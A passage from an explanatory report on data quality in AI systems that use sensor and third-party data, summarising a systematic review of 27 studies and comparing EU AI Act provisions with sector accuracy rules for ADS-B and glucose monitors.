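Developers who want to follow these documents need methods that cover a system's whole life, from the choice of sensors to retraining. Gopinath and colleagues looked for such methods in a systematic review of 27 studies published between January 2020 and February 2026. They identified 16 concerns about data quality, of which five related to the data's origin and handling and 11 to its content, such as missing values or wrong labels. Errors and noise in the values were a concern in 14 studies, but the sensor's condition was a concern in only five.

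Runtime monitoring was the most studied approach, covered by 11 studies. Only three addressed the integrity of training data or model updates, and one covered data requirements at the design stage. No study covered the whole life cycle. One study described telling an operator about unfamiliar input, but none tested whether operators understood such warnings or acted on them.

The review may have missed relevant work because its search required terms related to trust, which engineers studying sensor calibration may not use. One researcher made the selection and coding decisions, and Gopinath and colleagues rated 17 of the 27 studies as only moderate in quality. The review's finding that there is a shortage of research on earlier stages is more reliable than its exact counts.

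### Accuracy of third-party data

None of the general documents in the table explicitly requires a developer to document the accuracy of every outside source that a system uses in operation. The AI Act comes closest. Article 10 requires attention to the origin of training, validation and test data and to errors in them. Article 13 requires instructions to include "specifications for the input data", but only when appropriate. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", but a temperature feed could meet that description and still read 3 °C too high.

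Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of components or services to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. That information could include a sensor's error, but the article does not mention accuracy. A regulator could argue that nobody can show resilience to errors of unknown size, so Article 15 requires some measurement of accuracy. Regulators have not yet enforced Article 15, so this interpretation is untested.

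Some industries have much more specific rules. The US rules for ADS-B set minimum values for the accuracy and integrity codes that aircraft broadcast. A US regulation on glucose monitors that can supply readings to other companies' insulin-dosing systems sets minimum accuracy figures. Among other things, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a reference value.

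Such a rule gives insulin pump makers a tested accuracy figure to use in their designs. But the test is done on sensors made before approval, and the FreeStyle Libre 3 recall shows that a later manufacturing fault can make some sensors much less accurate. A pump that relies on the tested figure still needs a way to detect a bad sensor.
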